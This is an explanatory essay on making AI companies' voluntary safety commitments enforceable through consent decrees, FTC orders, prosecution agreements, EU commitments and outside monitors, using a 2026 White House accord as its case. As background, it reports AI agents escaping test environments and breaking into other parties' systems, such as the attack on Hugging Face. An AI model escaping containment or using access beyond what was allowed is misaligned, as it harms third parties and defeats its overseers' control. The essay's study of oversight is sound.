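# Consent decrees and corporate monitors as a way to make AI companies' voluntary oversight enforceable

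## Promises, orders and monitors: the basic terms

A consent decree is a court order whose terms the two sides negotiated. A corporate monitor is an outside person or firm that checks and reports on whether a company is keeping to a settlement, usually at the company's expense. For decades US agencies and prosecutors have used both on companies they accused of breaking the law, including banks, carmakers and social networks. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have now promised outside oversight too, but not as part of any legal case, and no court can hold them to it. The question is whether decrees and monitors, which have had mixed success in binding accused companies, could also bind AI developers.

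### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (xAI is part of SpaceX, so later government statements list SpaceX instead.) "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord covers ordinary present-day models. It is one page of text and one page of signatures.

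The signing followed several security failures. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's bots escaped a testing area in July and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other parties' systems without authorization, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

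The accord's answer is "four layers of controls and audits". The fullest account of the wording is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire story that gives the document a different title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to do the following:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways;
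- give an internal team the power to check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
- name an independent committee of its board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and sees that the company deals with whatever they find.

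The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. They acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the four steps into law, and said they were committed to them either way.

These steps had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) gives the resulting timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The deadline for the board committee is less firm, as each company "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House text reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets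 deadline for external auditor*.

These dates are specific enough that anyone can check in January whether a company has announced an auditor. But they are only start dates, and Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline with a signed engagement letter and no audit work done. The sequence is also a little odd, because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards it would presumably audit against, and those standards are the company's own.

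The larger gaps concern what happens if a company breaks its promises. The accord has no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, has enforcement powers under its own statute, but the accord does not add to them.

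Under the fourth layer, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International. In response to worries about enforcement, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage has happened. They have a point, because the accord's purpose is to catch faulty controls before anyone gets hurt, and a company can neglect its audits for years without causing an injury that anyone could sue over.

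Even the signatories disagree with the administration about how much the accord settled. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, recalls that social media companies also offered to police themselves a decade ago and calls such efforts "a proven failure".

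### Who can compel performance, and how?

American law has several ways to enforce a company's promise, and their names are easy to mix up. To compare them, suppose an AI developer hires its auditor on time. In March the auditor asks for the logs of a test in which a model reached the open internet, and the company refuses. For each method, the question is who can make the company hand over the logs.

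A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that by itself gives no one a right to go to court. If a company breaks one, its auditor can resign, journalists can write about it and customers can leave. A company that publicly promises one thing and does another may also be deceiving its customers, which is unlawful, but the government would have to prove the deception because the broken promise is not itself the offense.

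A **private contract** lets the other party sue if the company breaks its promise. By 31 December each signatory should have at least one such contract, with its auditor. This contract is of limited use because the auditor works for the company, which can usually renegotiate the job or end it. Courts normally award money for a broken contract and only sometimes order a party to perform, and an auditor that has received its fee has lost little that a court could compensate. Outsiders, including the public, generally cannot enforce a contract unless the parties wrote it for their benefit. An audit clause in a contract with a large customer would have more force. A government department that buys AI services could insist on one and stop buying if the company breached it.

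An **FTC consent order** is an order that the FTC itself issues with the company's agreement, typically to settle a charge of unfair or deceptive conduct. The agency's commissioners vote on it and no judge signs it. If the order requires the company to give an outside assessor its test logs, refusing them violates the order, and the government can ask a federal court for civil penalties. These can mount up, because each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. The FTC cannot collect the money on its own authority. It needs a court for that, but the court's question is now a narrow one, whether the company did what the order required. (The FTC has an investigation of AI companies open at present, though an investigation is a long way from an order.)

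A **consent decree** involves a judge from the start. The government files a complaint in court along with terms the company has already accepted. The judge reviews and signs the terms, which makes the company's promise a court order. Lawyers often call the decree a **stipulated order** when the two sides file the terms jointly. In the example, the government would go back to the same judge and ask for a finding of contempt, and the judge could impose fines that grow until the logs arrive.

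Parties can also settle a lawsuit with an ordinary contract, which the judge does not sign, and have the case dismissed. If someone then breaks the contract, the federal judge who dismissed the case usually cannot enforce it unless the dismissal order kept that power or included the settlement's terms, as the Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994). Some settlements combine a court order with an agency order, as Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC did.

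The remaining instruments come from criminal law. Under a **deferred prosecution agreement** (DPA), prosecutors file criminal charges and then suspend them while the company meets agreed terms. The company usually pays a penalty, accepts a written statement of what it did and improves its internal controls. It may also have to accept a monitor. If the company refuses to give the monitor its logs, prosecutors can declare a breach and take the charges to trial, with the company's own admissions as evidence. Under most of these agreements, prosecutors alone decide whether the company has breached the terms. A judge has to approve the delay of the trial, but appeals courts have left judges little room to supervise the terms.

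A **non-prosecution agreement** (NPA) works the same way, but without the filing. It is a contract in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges as long as the company keeps its side, and no judge sees it. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can bring the charges they held back. The company commonly agrees to pause the deadline for bringing charges so that this remains possible.

In a **guilty plea with probation**, the company is convicted, and the judge can sentence it to probation on the condition that it cooperates with a monitor. Refusing to hand over the logs would then violate its probation. The judge cannot imprison a company, so the options are to tighten the conditions, lengthen the probation within legal limits, or revoke it and resentence the company.

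| Instrument | Parties | Does a judge sign? | Who can enforce it? | Sanction for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with officials | No | Nobody, on the promise alone | Bad publicity |
| Private contract | The company and an auditor, customer or other partner | No | The other party, by suing | Damages, loss of the contract, sometimes an order to perform |
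| FTC consent order | The FTC and the company | No | The FTC or the Justice Department, through a federal court | Civil penalties, court orders |
| Consent decree or stipulated order | The government (or another plaintiff) and the company | Yes | The parties, before the judge | Contempt |
| DPA | Prosecutors and the company | Only to approve the delay of trial | Prosecutors | The suspended charges go ahead |
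| NPA | Prosecutors and the company | No | Prosecutors | Prosecutors file the charges they held back |
| Guilty plea with probation | Prosecutors and the company | Yes | The judge, usually at the request of prosecutors or a probation officer | Stricter conditions or a new sentence |

The table does not rank the instruments from weak to strong. An NPA involves no court, yet a company may fear the indictment that could follow a breach far more than an FTC penalty it can easily afford. Every row from the FTC order down starts with an accusation, and a company accepts the terms because it would rather not fight the government's claim. Nobody had accused the six companies in the accord of anything, which is a large part of why they could sign it so easily.

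### The company, the government, the court and the monitor

A settlement with outside oversight involves up to four participants. The company carries out the terms, opens its records and usually pays for everything. The government makes the accusation, negotiates the terms and later decides whether to act if the company fails to comply.

That last decision is discretionary, and even a well-drafted order won't constrain a company in practice if the enforcer doesn't want to enforce it. Khan raised this worry about the present FTC, telling ABC News that its chair has plainly said the president alone "calls all the shots" there. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but an enforcer could decline to act under any president.

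If a court is involved, it approves the terms, settles disputes about their meaning and punishes violations. Judges seldom look for problems themselves and mostly wait for a party to raise them.

The fourth role is the outside overseer. A **monitor** checks and reports on compliance with a settlement, often for several years, and often has the job of recommending changes. An **assessor** has the narrower task, under an FTC order, of evaluating the company's privacy or security program at set intervals and reporting the result. Some antitrust judgments provide for a **technical committee**, a group of outside experts with access to a company's software. The external auditor in the White House accord does work similar to an assessor's but is legally only a contractor.

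All these overseers can inspect a company but cannot punish it. Their right to information comes from the **access clause**, the part of the order that lists which records, staff, sites and systems they may examine. A good access clause entitles the auditor in the example to the logs. If the company still refuses to hand them over, the auditor can only report this to the government or, in some cases, the judge, who have the power to act.

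So oversight can fail in two ways. An overseer may see everything but report it only to people who lack the power or the will to act, which is the danger when an audit goes only to the company's board. Or the government may hold a strict order with heavy penalties but never learn of a breach, because its only information comes from the company. Khanna's proposal would address part of the first problem. An agency that received the audits would know much more than it does now, but without an order or a statute, it could not make a company fix what the auditor found.

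Judges appoint some corporate monitors, under consent decrees or as a condition of probation, and those monitors are officers of the court. But many monitors in Justice Department cases hold their posts under DPAs and NPAs, which are agreements with prosecutors, and have no authority from a judge. They have the access that the company agreed to give, and they report to the prosecutors and the company, not to the court. If the AI developer in the example had signed an NPA, the monitor could respond to the missing logs only by complaining to the prosecutors, who could then threaten charges, negotiate or drop the matter.

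## How a broken promise becomes an order

The Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", so a court can hold an AI company to its audit promise only if somebody has a legal claim against the company and a stake in winning it. Even a company that wants to be bound cannot just write the promise down and ask a judge to sign it.

The company can't recruit a friendly opponent either. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued a landlord for breaking federal rent controls. The landlord had arranged the suit, hoping a judge would strike the controls down, and the tenant had never met their supposed lawyer. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed as collusive.

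### What a consent decree needs

The two sides in a real lawsuit can agree to a court order that ends it, even if the company admits nothing. The Supreme Court settled this in *Swift v. United States* (1928). In 1920, the Justice Department had accused the country's largest meatpackers of monopolizing much of the food trade. The day the case was filed, the companies accepted a decree requiring them to give up their stockyards and stay out of much of the grocery business, without admitting that they had broken any law. Swift and Armour later tried to get out of the decree, arguing that without an admission there had never been a real dispute for the court to decide. Justice Brandeis disagreed because an injunction is meant to prevent future violations, and a court can issue one before anyone has proved a past violation.

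This rule would suit an AI developer because the company could accept outside audits without admitting that its models had harmed anyone. That matters if the company is also defending private lawsuits.

The government's accusation limits what the decree can contain. The rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), which lawyers usually cite as *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland*. A group of Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city for discrimination, and the city agreed to a decree that reserved some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union objected. The Court upheld the decree and explained that a consent decree must:

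- resolve a dispute that the court has the power to hear;
- fall within the general scope of the case as the complaint describes it;
- further the aims of the law behind the complaint.

Within those limits, the parties can agree to more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, which is the main attraction of a decree for AI oversight. A judge who found that a developer had misled its customers would be unlikely to give outside experts five years of access to its training runs, but the developer can agree to that. Under the "general scope" condition, however, a complaint about misleading subscription prices could not support a decree about biosecurity testing.

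The union also lost on whether the decree needed its consent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an outsider who joins a lawsuit can present evidence and objections but cannot block a decree by refusing to consent. The decree also put no duties on the union, which had agreed to none. So an AI safety group that joined a case could object that the audit terms were too weak, and the judge could approve them anyway. And a decree with a developer would not by itself oblige the cloud company that runs its models to open a data center to a monitor.

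Parties to a settlement can easily lose the court's help, as happened in *Kokkonen*, the 1994 case on settlements that a judge has not signed. An insurance agent and an insurer settled mid-trial and recited the terms to the judge in chambers. They then signed a dismissal that did not mention the terms. When they later disagreed about the return of some files, the same judge ordered the agent to comply. The Supreme Court reversed the order because the alleged breach of the settlement was a new contract dispute, which needed its own basis for being in federal court.

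The lesson also applies to private suits against AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action in a California state court over the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI settled that case by promising outside audits, the promise would be much easier to enforce if the parties asked the judge to keep jurisdiction over it, which California's rules allow. Both sides would have to want audits, though, and class-action plaintiffs often prefer money.

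### The FTC's procedure, step by step

An FTC consent order needs no judge, so the conditions for consent decrees don't apply to it directly. The FTC must still have a legal claim. Its usual claim comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A case that ends in a consent order and then a breach goes through seven steps:

1. FTC staff open an investigation, normally without announcing it.
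2. The agency sends civil investigative demands. These resemble subpoenas and can require documents, written answers or testimony under oath. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow a demand. If it simply refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.
3. Staff draft a complaint. The commissioners can issue it if they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest, which is a much lower bar than proof.
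4. The company signs a consent agreement, which contains the proposed order. It typically denies or declines to admit the allegations, and it gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal.
5. The commissioners vote to accept the agreement provisionally and publish it for public comment, usually for 30 days.
6. After reading the comments, they can make the order final, ask for changes or withdraw. A final order typically lasts 20 years.
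7. If the company later breaches the order, the FTC refers the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue for civil penalties. If the department does not take the case within 45 days, the FTC can sue by itself.

The FTC can also file its complaint in federal court instead of using its own procedure. A settlement there is a stipulated order, which must meet the *Local No. 93* conditions.

Companies usually face financial penalties at the last step, when they violate an order. Section 5 is so broad that a company may not know in advance exactly what it forbids, and Congress did not attach a general penalty to a first violation. Instead, it gave the FTC the power to order a company to stop. Once a company has its own order, it knows precisely what it must do and has much less excuse for not doing it.

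The FTC can still seek penalties in a first case if the company knowingly broke one of the agency's detailed rules, or knowingly did something that the FTC had already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. Some statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy, carry their own penalties. A first case can also produce money for victims. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, a company that sold AI-related business opportunities. But that case involved alleged violations of the FTC's rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, and no comparable rule covers promises about AI audits.

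In an ordinary case, a developer could break its audit promise, get caught by the FTC, and pay no penalty. The FTC would get an order, and the developer could then be penalized for violating that order.

### What counts as deception

The FTC set out its test in a policy statement in 1983, and courts have largely followed it. A practice is deceptive if:

- there is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
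- it would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone was in fact deceived.

The recent Workado case is a simple example of the test. The company sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text. According to DiResta, it told customers it had built the tool with a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned mainly to classify academic writing. The claim was false, a reasonable customer would have believed it, and it concerned how well the product worked, which is what people were paying for. Workado accepted an order against unsupported claims.

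DiResta finds that the FTC now favors cases like this one, about false claims to buyers, and has pulled back from cases that treat an AI tool as unlawful because someone might misuse it. A case about the White House accord would be rather different.

### A signatory with no auditor

Suppose one of the six companies has no external auditor on 1 January 2027. It signed the accord in September, took part in the December meeting that set the deadline, and has not explained the delay. Could the FTC bring a deception case?

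An FTC case would have to start with something the company said. The accord is a good candidate, since the company's leader signed it and Trump posted it publicly on social media. But the 31 December deadline comes from the White House's account of the later meeting, and a company could argue that this was the government's statement, not its own. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the date on its website.

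Next, the company would object that it made a promise about the future, and that breaking a promise doesn't make it a lie. Under the ordinary law of fraud, this is a good defense unless the company never meant to keep its word. The FTC has taken a broader view. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' personal information and then offered its customer list for sale as it went out of business. Toysmart may well have meant the promise when it made it. But its customers had handed over their information relying on a policy that was supposed to stay in force, and no one relies as directly on an AI company's auditor.

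The case would therefore depend largely on why there was no auditor. A company that had interviewed three firms and needed two more weeks would probably not have misled anyone. The FTC would have a much better case if internal emails showed that the company never planned to hire an auditor, or if its sales pages kept describing independent audits that did not exist. Those pages would make a false statement about the present, so the FTC would not need to rely on a broken promise.

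The company could also argue that it was talking to the government, not to its customers. The test concerns consumers, and the Constitution gives some protection to what companies tell officials about public policy. But the signing was a public event, which weakens this objection. The companies' leaders spoke to reporters at the White House, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told them the accord was "a start", as Duball reports. One purpose of such an event is surely to reassure people who use AI. Still, a court would more readily treat a statement as commercial if the company had used it to sell something.

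People often rely on nonbinding promises. Reasonable consumers could expect a company to hire an auditor even if they knew that nobody could sue over the audit, particularly after the company agreed to a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as "nonbinding," and a company could argue that no sensible reader would therefore have relied on it.

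The hardest part may be showing that the promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect customers' choices. It is easier to believe that a customer chose Workado's detector for its claimed accuracy than that someone chose a chatbot because its maker would soon hire an auditor. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but the company could try to rebut that presumption with surveys of its users. The FTC might have a stronger case with business customers, since a bank or hospital that connects an AI agent to its own systems has an obvious reason to care whether anyone has checked the controls. A contract or sales email that mentioned the audit would help a great deal.

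Based on the signature alone, the FTC would have a weak but not hopeless case, and a fairly strong one if the company had advertised the audit. A cautious company could easily protect itself by announcing before the deadline that it will not hire an auditor after all. This would look terrible, but the FTC would then find it hard to show under Section 5 that the company was still misleading anyone.

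Some commentators are more confident. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, wrote three days after the signing that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the accord and "will be watching" whether the companies keep them. This is right as a warning, since the FTC can act against a company that deceives people about its commitments and has often done so over privacy promises. But Zweifel-Keegan does not analyze the elements of deception.

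Corporate lawyers seem to take the risk seriously anyway. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The threat of enforcement could also lead companies to make vaguer promises, such as saying they "aim to work with outside experts", which give the FTC very little to use in a case against them.

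### Getting from "don't mislead" to "open your logs"

Even if the FTC won, it might not get an audit. The simplest order would prohibit the company from misrepresenting its use of outside auditors. The company could obey that order for 20 years by hiring no auditor and saying nothing about audits.

To require more, the FTC would need **fencing-in** relief, meaning terms that go beyond the exact violation to keep the company from returning to the same behavior in a slightly different way. The Supreme Court approved the idea in *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), holding that the agency may "close all roads to the prohibited goal". For example, a shop that lied about one brand of vitamin might get an order that covers its claims about every health product it sells.

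The extra terms must be reasonably related to the violation. Courts consider how serious and deliberate it was, how easily the company could repeat it with other products, and whether the company has done something similar before. Two years of invented audits would therefore justify far more than the minimal terms justified by one missed deadline.

An access clause counts as fencing-in because no general federal law requires an AI company to show an outsider its test logs, and refusing to show them is not deceptive in itself. The FTC would have to connect the clause to the violation. It could argue that if a company has lied about whether anyone checks its safety controls, its future statements about those controls can't be trusted unless somebody independent sees the underlying records. That argument is reasonable for records about the controls, but it would be a stretch to use it for unlimited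 access, including to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or unreleased research.

The wording would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical testing company to set up a "reasonable" data security program, because neither the company nor a judge could tell what would violate the order. The accord's phrase "robust internal controls" would have the same problem if the FTC copied it into an order. It would be much easier to enforce a clause that required the company to hand over, within ten days of a request, the complete logs of any test in which a model reached an outside system.

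LabMD had fought its case, but a company that signs a consent agreement gives up its right to challenge the terms in court, so the FTC can often get more by negotiating than it could defend before a judge. A strong access clause is therefore most likely to come from a settlement. The strength of the underlying legal claim still matters. The company's lawyers will offer less if they think the FTC would lose, and later commissioners can undo an order that rests on a weak claim, as the FTC did in 2025 with its order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

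### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC may not need the accord. On 30 September 2026, a day after the signing, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology could pose to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents.

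*FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating whether the companies broke the FTC Act. The agency says the investigation began in the summer. An official told the New York Post that it began before the Hugging Face incident, but also that it began "a few weeks ago", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having disclosed that incident in July. Either way, the investigation began before the accord, so it can't have started over broken promises under the accord.

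The FTC also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR does the kind of work that the accord's external auditors would do, so the agency may learn something from the investigation about how outside testing of these companies works in practice.

The FTC's formal demands followed on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each received more than 50 pages of demands, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials is the most clearly relevant to a deception case, because it would let the FTC compare what each company told customers about safety with the company's own incident records.

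On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors the same day, as Curi (2026) noted in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An order, unlike a one-off payment, could require such design changes.

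The incidents could support a claim of unfairness, which the missing auditor cannot. Section 5 prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has often used this theory against companies with poor data security. It could argue that a developer that let its agents escape from a test and break into other people's systems had failed to take basic precautions. The owners of those systems had no say in the test and no way to avoid it. The FTC would still need to show that the injury was substantial and that the victims count as consumers, which may be disputed if they are mostly businesses.

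A claim of this kind would also make outside oversight easier to justify. If the company violated the law by failing to contain its agents, it makes sense to require it to fix the containment and have an outsider check it. The access clause could cover containment tests and their logs, which are close to what the accord's auditor would want to see. Having already volunteered for an audit, the company would also find it awkward to argue that one was an unreasonable burden.

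It is less clear whether the FTC wants such an order. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, dissented from the original Rytr settlement, arguing that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. The agent attacks come much closer to meeting that standard than Rytr's writing tool did. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that in late September Ferguson rejected the idea that companies could blame their agents for what the agents did, saying that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new AI laws, which makes existing laws more important to the FTC.

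Ferguson also co-heads the White House task force, so he is the official best placed to know that a company missed its deadline, and he runs the agency that could act on it. This could speed up enforcement, or it could encourage the administration to settle the matter informally.

FTC investigations often last more than a year, and many close without any public action. By early December 2026, the agency had announced no complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic and no settlement with either.

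## Commitments made binding by the European Commission and state attorneys general

When the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, investigates a company, the company can offer to change its behavior, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding without a judge's approval. The Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fines itself, although the company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts afterwards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got binding promises from OpenAI in October 2025 by setting conditions when OpenAI needed them not to object to its planned restructuring.

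### The antitrust model

The EU procedure comes from Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, which is part of antitrust law. The Commission sends the company a preliminary assessment of what seems to be wrong, and the company offers commitments. The Commission publishes a summary and gives rivals, customers and anyone else at least a month to comment, and the comments often lead the company to improve its offer. The Commission can then make the commitments binding, usually for a fixed number of years, and close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law.

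If the company later breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case or fine it up to 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover. It has to prove only that the company broke the commitment, not that the original conduct was illegal. In 2009, for example, Microsoft promised to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. From May 2011 to July 2012, it failed to show the screen to about 15 million users. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own reports that it was complying, fined the company €561 million in 2013.

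A **monitoring trustee**, the EU's counterpart to a corporate monitor, can catch such failures and report them to the Commission. In 2007 an EU court ruled, in another Microsoft case, that the Commission had no authority to make the company pay for a trustee who could demand access to its staff, documents and source code independently of the Commission. A company can still volunteer for more than the Commission could order, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Commission v Alrosa* (2010). American law has much the same rule for consent decrees.

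### AliExpress and its trustee

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has its own version of the procedure for the largest platforms. Under Article 71, a platform can offer commitments once the Commission has opened formal proceedings. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of turnover.

The European Commission (2024) opened proceedings against AliExpress, Alibaba's online marketplace, on 14 March 2024, on suspicion that it had broken ten articles of the act. Fifteen months later it accepted a package of commitments that run for five years. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), AliExpress promised, among other things, to:

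- bring in outside specialists to look for "hidden links" (fake listings that sellers use to sell counterfeits) and for medicines on the site;
- verify sellers' identities more thoroughly, with extra checks on anyone selling food supplements;
- let people report illegal products without an account, and appeal decisions easily;
- keep a searchable archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to public data.

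An internal AliExpress team tracks all this and regularly reports to a monitoring trustee. The trustee reports to the Commission in November 2025, after the first and second years, and whenever it notices an anomaly. No reports are scheduled for the last three years. The Commission's summary does not mention a right for the trustee to examine AliExpress's systems directly, so the trustee may depend heavily on what the company sends. The Commission does not seem to have published any of the trustee's reports.

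Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, called the commitments precedent-setting and expected them to bring AliExpress into compliance in six areas. The commitments did not cover the most serious issue. On the day it accepted them, the Commission issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products on its site, and in July 2026 it fined the company €550 million for this failure (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Foo, reporting for Reuters, called the fine a record and the third under the DSA.

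The Commission fined AliExpress for overestimating how well its detection system worked, underestimating its moderators' workload and failing to measure whether banned products came back, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The fine was not for breaking the commitments. AliExpress called it "disproportionate" and said it did not reflect the company's improvements, Fortune (2026) reports. The company had until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing the problems, and the Commission is due to decide on the plan in December.

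AliExpress's commitments mostly covered things an outsider can check fairly easily, such as whether a button or an archive exists. The fine concerned whether the company had assessed its own risks honestly and competently, which is much closer to what an auditor of an AI developer would have to judge.

### Article 93(3) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares it to the antitrust version. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start a "structured dialogue" with the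 developer. If the developer then offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A promise only to hire an auditor might not qualify, because commitments have to be measures that reduce a risk. A promise to keep dangerous tests off the open internet, and to have an outside expert check the isolation before each one, would fit much better.

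It is less clear what the Commission could do if the developer broke a commitment. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act's relevant rules, failing to supply information properly, denying access for an evaluation, or failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. It does not list breaking a commitment. A measure that a developer offered is not obviously one that the Commission "requested", and Article 101 mentions these commitments only as a factor in setting the size of a fine.

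In July 2026, EU lawmakers amended the act to add a clearer rule for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built on its maker's own model. *Article 75b* creates a separate commitments procedure for these systems, and *Article 75c* expressly makes breaking those commitments punishable, with additional penalties that can grow each day. Lawmakers made no such change to Article 101.

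The Commission would still have options under Article 93(3). Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it reopen a closed case if a developer breaks its commitments. It could then fine the developer for the original violation, or formally request the measure the developer had committed to and fine it for refusing. It could also argue that breaking a binding commitment violates the act. But a developer could contest any of this, and the first two options require the Commission to reopen a case it had closed.

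### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Article 93(3) appears to be unused so far. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, including whether any of the victims were in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

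On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

A formal investigation could lead to binding commitments if the AI Office opened a structured dialogue and one of the companies offered better containment. But before the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation of the model that raises "serious and substantiated concern". To carry out an evaluation, its procedural rules let it require access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. It can also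 make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. If it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months.

The companies' best defense is probably that the AI Act exempts research. Both sets of attacks happened during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the attacks. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the companies' lawyers expect this defense to succeed, the companies will have little reason to offer substantial commitments.

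The matter could also end with an informal promise from OpenAI. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those are not enough. A promise made in such a dialogue would not be binding under Article 93(3) and would have many of the weaknesses of the White House accord.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

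OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so either Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, or Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could have sued to stop the plan.

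OpenAI changed the plan. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). The attorneys general also obtained safety terms, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

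- on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits;
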